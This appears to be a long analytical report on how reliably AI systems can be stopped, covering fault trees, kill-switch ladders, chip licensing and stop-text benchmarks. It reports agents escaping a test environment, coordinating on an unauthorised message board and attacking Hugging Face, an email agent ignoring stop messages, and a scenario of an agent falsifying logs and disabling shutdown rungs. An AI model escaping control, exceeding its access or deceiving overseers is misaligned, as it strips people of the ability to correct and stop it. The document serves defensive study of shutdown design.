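With complete dependence, adding the remote trigger reduces failure on demand from 5.1 to 2.2 per cent, rather than to 0.2 per cent as in the original fault tree. The remote trigger is still worth having, but it prevents 29 missed stops in 1,000 emergencies instead of 49.

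An automatic trigger with its own sensor is much more valuable when the people share a blind spot. In the original tree, adding it as a third trigger prevented only about one missed stop in 1,000 emergencies. With the shared blind spot, it reduces failure on demand from 2.2 to 0.14 per cent, preventing about 20 missed stops in 1,000 emergencies. The break-even ratio for accepting its false shutdowns drops from about 2,000 to about 100. These benefits disappear if the trigger relies on the same faulty sensor as the people.

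### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a company taking too long to stop its own AI agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, when agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators worked for or with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report.

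| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that an internal service has been compromised, rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
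| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the models' workloads shut down, then finds and stops one more |

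The alert of 19 July came eight days and seven hours after the first theft of data, and the first stop command came five and a half hours after the alert. Detection therefore accounted for about 97 per cent of the delay, and a faster way of sending the stop command would have shortened it very little.

The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped about 21 hours after the first theft, and Hugging Face later ended the attack by locking out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped early, but could not identify it. If they are right, a process with no known connection to the attack may have done more to end it than any deliberate action by OpenAI.

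OpenAI traced the attack to its agents partly by luck. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. OpenAI dates this to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a conference talk by the company, puts it a day earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them.

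### Noticing without stopping

If the delay is measured from 27 June instead of 11 July, most of it was in deciding to stop the run. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity and correctly traced it to the test two weeks before the attack, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

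One early signal came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, after the outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security flaw in one service, fixed that flaw and restarted the tests. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

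The decision of 27 June was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity by design, so an alert traced to such a test would have looked like a false alarm. A missed diagnosis would be almost impossible after two weeks according to THERP's curve, but the curve describes crews who know what kinds of accident to expect. OpenAI's staff understood where the activity came from but didn't recognise it as an emergency. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that authority was also unclear.

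Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on an IT company's blog, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but staff failed to raise their severity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and that a severe alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The OpenAI alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI does not blame staffing for the delay, but H in a fault tree should probably be higher at weekends than on weekdays.

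### Would 30 minutes be fast enough?

OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause an activity. The events of 19 July suggest that this could help a great deal. The agents kept running for five and a half hours while staff investigated the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and one agent solved its assigned test problem three minutes before staff began stopping the runs. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have stopped the agents about two hours before they reached those secrets.

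On 11 July, the same rule would have been too slow if the alert had come when the agents first stole internal data, because they posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. Preventing that would have required an alert before the agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after its investigation had led it to improve the monitors' ability to spot the behaviour in this incident. A better test would be whether the same monitors catch a different kind of incident.

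### An agent that had to read its own stop command

A stop command can fail even when someone notices the problem and decides to act almost immediately, as happened to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. In February 2026, by her own account, she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions by chat, to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting them without waiting. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

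Yue's messages were instructions to the agent, so they could stop it only if it processed and obeyed them. This made the agent the final element in its own shutdown path. She thought it had already lost her instruction to wait when it condensed a long conversation to save space. A remote command that ended the program, or withdrew its access to her email, would not have needed the agent's cooperation. The case is therefore good evidence against using a chat message as a remote trigger, but weak evidence against remote triggers in general.

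### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, were present when its software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, but they took 45 minutes to stop it. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which new customer orders accidentally activated when Knight began using the new software that day. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

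Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Once trading had started, staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there as well and increased the losses.

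A simple automatic trigger could have prevented most of the loss. The account where the unwanted trades built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control on its trading. The firm built up positions worth several billion dollars in 45 minutes, so it would have passed the limit within seconds. A program that compared the account's position with the limit could have stopped trading then, before any person could have diagnosed the fault.

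Automatic triggers suit dangers where the harm shows up directly in a quantity that a program can measure. At Hugging Face, by contrast, a trigger would have had to distinguish an agent attacking the wrong target from thousands attacking the right one.

### How rockets moved the decision on board

Rocket engineers have gone further than most in automating the decision to stop. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches a rocket's path and, if it strays towards people, sends a radio command that destroys it or shuts down its engines. This remote trigger depends on tracking equipment, a radio link and a person who may have only seconds to act.

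In an autonomous flight termination system, a computer on the rocket compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers set before launch. If the rocket goes outside those limits, the computer ends the flight without a human command. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

Three months later, safety officials using the older arrangement ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after launch. They had stopped receiving the rocket's position, and their procedure required them to end the flight. Rocket Lab's investigation found that a contractor had set up a piece of ground equipment incorrectly and that the rocket had been flying normally. An on-board system would not have needed that equipment to locate the rocket. Its own sensors can fail, but a radio link failure can no longer cause a missed or false stop.

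An on-board system can give the destruct command correctly and still fail to destroy a rocket quickly. This happened in April 2023, on the first flight of SpaceX's Starship with its booster. The rocket lost several engines and began to tumble. The on-board system gave the destruct command and the explosive charges went off, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds. Detection, decision and transmission had all worked, but the charges were too weak for the rocket, and SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight.

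AI companies cannot directly copy the rocket's on-board computer. Engineers can draw the limits of a safe flight on a map before launch, and a rocket outside them is dangerous whatever the reason. Few AI systems have such a clear boundary. Limits on spending, the number of running agents or connections to outside addresses may come closest, but a system could do harm without exceeding them.

### Bainbridge's objection

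*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument against relying on automation. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, which is usually the hardest part. Designers also ask people to monitor the automatic system, although people cannot pay close attention for long to a display that rarely changes. Because operators rarely do the job themselves, they lose the skill they need when the automation fails.

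SPAR-H can be used to estimate the size of Bainbridge's effect in the hall. Suppose the automatic trigger handles so many emergencies that staff get out of practice. SPAR-H multiplies the chance of a failed diagnosis by ten for people with little experience, so staff and the remote operator would miss 20 per cent of emergencies instead of 2 per cent. With an automatic trigger that fails 2 per cent of the time, failure on demand would rise from 0.14 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is still well below the 2.2 per cent for practised staff with no automatic trigger.

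But if the automatic trigger misses more than about one emergency in ten, the hall would be safer without it. A thermostat should easily do better than that, but a monitor that has to recognise dangerous behaviour by an AI system might not, especially if the behaviour is new. Regular drills would help in either case, because staff would otherwise get practice only when the trigger fails.

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that people are too slow in some emergencies, however well they have trained. Bainbridge accepted this, and thought the response had to be automatic when a failure develops faster than an operator can respond. Knight's staff could not have acted within seconds, and a safety officer may not be able to either when a rocket veers off course. In such cases it matters little if people lose their skill, because they could not have used it in time.

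Speed matters less when people are already watching closely. Salem's operators, who were worried about the water level, took only about three seconds to step in the first time the automatic system failed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also relies on people to step in, but software does the monitoring. The rule suits an attack that builds up over days, as long as the software raises the alarm early. Under the same rule, Knight Capital could have lost about $300 million before anyone had to stop.

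## Stopping an AI system that runs in many places

The AI system in the imaginary hall is easy to stop because it runs nowhere else. The most capable systems run on many machines at once, so, as Axios puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". Even if staff notice the danger and decide in time to act, they have to stop the system at every site and keep it stopped.

### A hundred halls

Suppose the AI system runs in 100 halls like the first one. Each has a handle and a remote trigger, and each fails to stop in 0.2 per cent of emergencies. If n sites fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least one keeps running is:

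1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 halls this is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

| Number of halls | Chance that at least one keeps running | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 |

To reduce to 1 per cent the chance that at least one of 100 halls keeps running, the company would need each hall to fail only once in 10,000 emergencies. Adding triggers would not be enough, because each hall's breaker sticks once in 1,000 times. Even with perfect triggers, the chance would be 9.5 per cent. A second breaker and an automatic trigger in every hall would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent if the two breakers failed independently, or to about 2 per cent if their failures were as closely linked as those of Salem's breakers.

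How much an 18 per cent chance matters depends on what the system can do from one hall. If it answers customers' questions, one hall still running out of 100 leaves it with 1 per cent of its capacity, and a technician can drive there and open the breaker. But if it can start new copies of itself, one hall may be enough to undo the whole shutdown.

The halls are also unlikely to fail independently. An operator would probably send all 100 stop commands from the same console with the same password, and console and login faults made up 0.007 of the remote path's 0.02 probability of failure. If every hall shares those faults, the chance that at least one keeps running falls slightly, to 16 per cent, because the failures cluster in fewer emergencies. But the chance that five or more keep running rises from about 2 in a million to about 1 in 250. Separate consoles are therefore worth paying for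 if the harm grows with the number of halls still running, but they don't help if even one running hall is unacceptable.

### What undoes a partial stop

Large computing services use supervisor programs that compare the number of copies running with the number requested, and start replacements when there are too few. A supervisor generally can't tell whether a copy crashed or staff stopped it. If a system runs in 100 data halls and staff stop 60 of them, the supervisor may try to run the missing copies in the other 40. Staff therefore need to set the requested number to zero, or stop the supervisor, before they stop anything else.

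Some copies may run on computers that the developer doesn't control, because the developer licensed the model to another company or somebody stole it. A company can also lose track of what it runs itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the workloads of the models involved, and then found one more.

Agents can also be harder to stop because they have two parts, a model and a harness, which may run in different places and belong to different companies. The harness is the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions the model selects. If the model's owner cuts off access, a harness set up to use several models can switch to another and continue the task. Stopping the agent then requires blocking the harness or revoking its passwords and keys.

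When a system can start new copies of itself, stopping them quickly matters as much as stopping them reliably. Suppose each copy starts a new one every 12 hours, and staff take six hours on average to find and stop each copy. Each copy then starts an average of half a new copy before staff stop it, so the copies die out. If staff take 24 hours, each copy starts an average of two, and the number grows even if staff stop every copy they find. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) exclude such fast-moving systems from their analysis in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They think that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone can detect it and issue an order, and that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device.

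### Who can intervene, and where

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts possible interventions into levels, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the infrastructure level, somebody could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. At the network level, they could temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

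Each level also has one or more "intervention owners", who are technically able to carry out the stop. An intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Someone who wants to stop a system in a single hall usually works for the company that owns the breaker, but if the system runs at 100 sites, they may first have to find out whom to contact.

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, the right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may be able to stop the misuse by blocking internet addresses, restricting access to the model or blocking a harness. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions by different owners. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls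 that intervention and how to check that it worked. The bill in the US House would rely on the AI company for much of this. The German broadcaster DW explains that the proposed kill switch is a set of technical processes that the company would disable or slow down, not a physical switch.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

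| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure that the developer doesn't control |
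| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the owner of the building | Many companies control the routes, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

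Disconnecting a facility from the network requires closing every route. If a facility has 20 routes and officials have an independent 98 per cent chance of closing each one, at least one stays open in 33 per cent of cases.

Each rung of the ladder is there in case the others fail, but this protection is weaker if one cause can disable several rungs. If each of the first five failed independently one time in five, all five would fail together only about once in 3,000 emergencies. Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures would not be independent if the AI system were working against its operators. The system could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, tamper with the computers that carry the order, or falsify the monitoring data so that nobody sees a problem. It would then be a common cause of failure at several rungs, like corrosion in a pair of breakers, but unlike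 corrosion it could seek out and disable the rungs that still worked.

Their example is an agent that a medium-sized firm has built on a licensed model and runs on rented computers. The developer doesn't control the firm's version of the model, so it can't shut it down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates unlisted credentials for itself, and gives the firm false logs. The scenario is imaginary and requires an agent that is very good at hiding. But the commercial arrangements are ordinary, and they alone make the third rung unavailable.

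Trying interventions one at a time, from least to most disruptive, also takes time. If each of the first five takes two hours to try and check, officials reach the power grid after ten hours. If each copy of the system starts a new one every 12 hours, that delay could decide whether the shutdown works. It therefore seems better to try several interventions at once against a system that can copy itself, and to accept the extra disruption. One narrow intervention will often be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model.

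Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The number of sites, which is n in the formula for the 100 halls, would also be unknown. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

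### Cutting the grid connection

At least three times since July 2024, large groups of data centres in the eastern United States have left the grid at the same moment and switched to their own backup power. One of these events, in February 2025, took about 1,500 megawatts off the grid, according to PJM. The events of July 2024 and July 2026 show why cutting grid power is a weak way to stop computers and how a sudden disconnection affects other grid users. The 2024 figures come from NERC, and the 2026 figures come from PJM (2026) and a PJM news account.

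| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line | A mechanical failure took out a 230-kilovolt line |
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest frequency (normally 60 hertz) | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Recovery | Frequency back to normal in about 4 minutes | Imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes |

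When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce more than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 it reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it. In 2026, according to PJM, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, and controls at other data centres responded by disconnecting another 1,099 megawatts. A government that disconnected some data centres could therefore cause others to disconnect.

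Neither event caused a blackout, and PJM found no stuck breakers or faulty protective relays in 2026. The grid's equipment cleared the faults correctly both times. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, believes the data centres disconnected because their controls were too sensitive.

If each of the 100 imaginary halls drew 50 megawatts, cutting them all off at once would remove 5,000 megawatts of demand, about a third more than in 2026. Grid operators who knew in advance could reduce generation first and disconnect the halls in stages, but that would give the AI system more time. They would also have poor information to plan with. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load that NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance. Operators would also need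 to reconnect the halls slowly, since NERC warns that a large load that returns too quickly can unbalance the grid.

The computers might still run on backup power after the grid supply is cut, and the authorities have good reason to prefer disconnecting sites that have it. In July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional grid-reliability organisation, the US Department of Energy approved emergency orders that allowed supply cuts to data centres with backup generators, as a last resort to spare homes and other customers from outages. As with the Texas law, officials chose the customers best able to keep working without the grid.

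These orders show that the federal government can authorise a disconnection when electricity is short, but not that it could use the same powers against a dangerous AI system while the grid is healthy. The new rules being developed also concern the grid. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November. PJM expects that requirements for data centres to stay connected through minor disturbances will follow in 2027. These should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they won't give anyone a way to turn off the servers.

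### Chips that need a licence to run

A switch inside the chip would avoid the problem of backup power, and could work even if nobody knew where the chip was. In the usual proposal, the chip runs only while it has a valid licence, and the authority that issues licences stops it by not issuing another.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had approved, up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

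Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, works out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. A licence is a small file that gives the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identity of the chip and a serial number. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to verify the signature. The chip then goes through four steps:

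1. When it starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence that is valid and unused.
2. If it finds none, it requests one and refuses to compute until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and returns to the first step.

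Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The method is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection. An owner can collect the identity numbers of disconnected chips, send them to the regulator by email and load the licences by hand. But the owner could save up licences and keep the chips running long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before regulators grant new licences, they ask for proof that each chip has used its old ones.

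Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data to the left or the right, and allows it only while it has some allowance left:

1. At power-on, the allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
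3. The authority returns a licence that is valid only for that random number.
4. The circuit verifies the licence and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the circuit blocks its part of the chip.

Anyone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the operations they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

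This applies redundancy to stopping, and the rates of false shutdown add up as they did for triggers. If each circuit has a one-in-a-million chance each year of failing in a way that blocks the chip's operation, a chip with 10,000 circuits has about a 1 per cent chance of failing this way each year. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use, but says chip designers already make many other circuits reliable enough.

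The allowance is zero at power-on, so if staff cut the power to a hall, supervisor software can't restart the AI system there when the electricity returns. Somebody must first obtain new licences. A chip with the firmware version could restart by itself if it had an unused licence in memory. The drawback of the zero allowance is that an ordinary power cut would also leave the hall waiting for the authority to issue new licences.

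All three designs are still proposals, but some of their components already exist. CNAS notes that chips from leading firms have many of the necessary security features, and that some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. Petrie judged from the manufacturer's public documentation that the H100 could probably support the firmware version, but he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free to record used licences. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. CNAS estimated that tamper-resistant hardware would take 18 months to four years. The embedded circuits would take longer to have an effect, because manufacturers need years to design new chips and customers need more years to replace the old ones.

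Chip makers may not want to build any of this. NVIDIA argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, but it wouldn't require kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any such requirement.

### When the licence server fails

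A licence that needs renewal acts as a heartbeat for a whole fleet of chips. To assess Nvidia's objection, suppose every chip in the 100 halls has a licence that lasts for a fixed time, and requests a renewal from one central server when half of that time is left. If the server fails, each chip's licence still has between half and all of its time left.

| Each licence lasts | Longest outage that stops no chips | Time for an intended stop to reach the last chip |
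|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week |

The chips cannot distinguish a server failure from a deliberate refusal to renew licences, so a fleet that survives a 12-hour outage will also run for at least 12 hours after the authority decides to stop it. If chips with one-day licences renewed them only at the last moment, a six-hour outage would stop a quarter of the fleet. Renewing more often would let the fleet survive longer outages, but an intended stop would still take up to a day.

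Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that staff have time to restore a broken connection, by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site if necessary. That is reasonable for his main purpose, preventing people from using stolen or smuggled chips for months, but it is far too slow for many emergencies. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents had stopped about 21 hours after the first theft of data. If the chips had needed one-day licences and the issuer had stopped granting them at the moment of the theft, the last licences would have expired about three hours after those agents had stopped.

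Now suppose that once every ten years the server has an outage long enough to exhaust the licences. This adds an average of 0.1 false shutdowns per hall per year, the same number that the remote path added. But a false command on a remote path stops only one hall, and the other 99 can take over some of its work, whereas the licence server outage stops all 100 at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could continue at reduced capacity after a licence expires, instead of shutting down. That would limit the damage from a broken server, but it would also leave a dangerous system running slowly.

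The outage would put little strain on the grid because the chips' licences would expire at different times. Demand would fall by 5,000 megawatts over 12 hours, or about 7 megawatts a minute. If the authority had issued all the licences at midnight, the whole load could disappear at once.

A company could reduce outages by adding servers run by separate authorities. The number of authorities that must agree to a renewal then determines how often outages occur and how often licences are still renewed after a stop order. The table assumes that each authority is unreachable 1 per cent of the time and that, in 2 per cent of emergencies, it keeps issuing licences after a stop order, perhaps because nobody turned off an automatic renewal program. It also assumes that the authorities fail independently.

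| Who has to approve a renewal | Renewals unavailable | Licences continue after a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0008% |

If any one of three authorities can renew a licence, outages almost never matter, but a stop order works only if all three obey it. If all three have to approve, any one of them can stop the fleet, on purpose or by breaking down. Two out of three is again a good compromise. Petrie suggests a similar rule, mainly in case somebody steals a regulator's key. But the 0.12 per cent figure describes a worse failure than the hall's 0.2 per cent, because it leaves all 100 halls running. It would also be too low if the authorities could fail for a shared reason, such as relying on one official to notify all three.

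The worst false shutdown would be permanent. Petrie notes that if somebody destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would never run again. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

### Does an agent stop when a web page tells it to?

Breakers and licences work only with the cooperation of whoever owns the building, makes the chip or controls the software. The owner of a website that an agent is attacking does not have that cooperation, and can usually influence the agent only through what it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests this approach with KILLBENCH, a benchmark that provides one of the few measurements of how often an external stop signal works on AI agents.

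In each trial, an agent receives a harmful task to carry out on a website in a closed test environment. The 550 tasks cover eight kinds of harm, such as collecting personal data, harassment and scanning a site for weaknesses. The second page the agent visits contains text intended to make it stop. Lee and colleagues count a success if the agent halts as soon as it encounters the text, before doing anything harmful. They exclude agents that had already refused the task.

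The tests covered GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen3.5 modified to remove its safety training. Some agents could also process images, and some were instructed to ignore stop signals in web pages. With no stop text, agents running on Gemma4 completed 99.5 per cent of the harmful tasks without halting. The figure was 92.7 per cent for Grok-4.3, 60.5 per cent for Qwen3.6 and 37.8 per cent for GPT-5.2.

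Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text. They also gave harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2 to see whether the text would stop those tasks too.

| Stop text | Harmful agents that halted (average) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Written by an automated search over many candidates | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A direct instruction written by hand | 46.3% | 0.8% |
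| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised on a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98.1 per cent, for Grok-4.3 agents that could process images. The averages for individual models were much lower, from 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 8.9 per cent for Gemma4. Instructions to ignore stop signals also helped agents to continue. On Grok-4.3, they cut the share of agents halted by the automatically written text from 71 to 31 per cent.

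The text is far less reliable than a breaker. If 100 agents read it and each halts with the best observed probability of 98.1 per cent, about two continue on average. If the agents behave independently, the chance that at least one continues is 85 per cent. At the average halting probability of 47.1 per cent, about 53 continue. Copies of one model reading the same page would probably not behave independently, so the number that continue could vary widely between incidents.

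The stopping rate on real websites is probably lower still, because every agent in the benchmark that had not already refused saw the text. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might discard the text before the model read it. If only half of the agents saw the text, 47 per cent would fall to about 24. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and did not measure whether an agent that continued caused the harm.

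The handwritten instruction stopped nearly every agent on GPT-5.2, whether its task was harmful or harmless, so a website that displayed it on every page would also block its customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where misuse would do the most damage, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk data export tools. Customers could then use agents on most of the site, but an agent doing harm on the other pages would not encounter the instruction.

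## Attacks on the shutdown path

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but people can also make a shutdown mechanism fail on purpose. An attacker can forge a stop, triggering a shutdown that nobody with authority ordered, or block a stop that somebody with authority did order. In the hall's calculations, a forged stop counts as a false shutdown and a blocked stop as a failure on demand. But an attacker can wait until the failure will do the most harm, whereas accidents happen at more or less random times.

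### Who can reach the switch

Anyone who wants to misuse the hall's handle has to get into the building, and can then shut down only that hall. A remote trigger takes commands from a network, so anyone who can reach the network can try to misuse it from far away. They could use a stolen password to send a stop command, and if the company controls all 100 of its halls from one console, they could stop all of them. They might also block the operator's command by cutting the link or flooding it with traffic, neither of which requires a password.

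Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* quotes TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies. He supports the House bill in principle but expects people to try to steal the shutdown buttons at AI companies, fake shutdown orders or demand a ransom.

What an attacker can achieve depends on whether the hall shuts down when a command arrives, as with a shunt-trip, or when a regular signal stops, as with a heartbeat or a chip licence. The table covers systems in which the sender signs each message with a secret key, which lets the receiver reject forgeries.

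| What the attacker does | Hall stops when a command arrives | Hall stops when a signal ceases |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the link | Blocks a real stop | Causes a false shutdown |
| Steals a copy of the key | Can forge a stop | Can keep the hall running after a stop order |
| Destroys every copy of the key | Blocks a real stop | Stops the hall until somebody replaces the equipment that checks the key |

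Petrie chose chips that stop when their licences run out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that a thief has shielded and disconnected from the internet. But with this design, anyone who can block new licences for long enough can also stop the chips.

The voting rule determines how many command paths an attacker must defeat to forge a stop or block one. If any one of three remote commands can stop the hall, an attacker can forge a stop by taking over one path but must disable all three to block one. If all three commands have to agree, the attacker needs all three paths to forge a stop and only one to block it. With two-out-of-three voting, either attack requires defeating two paths. Having to defeat a second path makes an attack harder only if the paths don't share a flaw.

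### The off switch in the electricity meter

Electricity companies faced this problem on a large scale years before AI companies did. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines smart meters, which let a company read a household's electricity use and switch off its supply remotely. Europe and North America were about to install hundreds of millions of them. A major attraction for the companies was that the switch made unpaid bills easier to deal with. European companies generally couldn't cut off customers who didn't pay, but they could move them to a prepaid tariff, which often took a court order and a home visit. In Italy, the utility ENEL had installed more than 30 million smart meters and was already making the change remotely, at much lower cost.

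Anderson and Fuloria, both at Cambridge, feared that somebody would use the same switch against a whole country. Until then, an attacker who wanted to cause a national blackout had to damage power stations, transmission lines or substations, which the industry was learning to defend. With smart meters, the attacker could instead take over the computer that sends commands to the meters. In their worst case, the attacker tells every meter to switch off and then to replace its secret key with one that the company doesn't know. The company can't switch the meters back on, so electricians have to go from house to house bypassing them with cables. Millions of homes have no power for days or weeks. The attacker might be a hostile government, a criminal demanding a ransom or a disgruntled former employee.

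Most of the remedies discussed slow down a command or involve more people in it, so they are better suited to shutoffs over unpaid bills than to emergency shutoffs.

| Remedy for meters | How it limits an attack | Difficulty for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Customers hear about a switch to prepayment 14 days ahead | The emergency would be over |
| Rate limit | Equipment lets companies take over only a few thousand meters a day | A real stop may have to reach every site at once |
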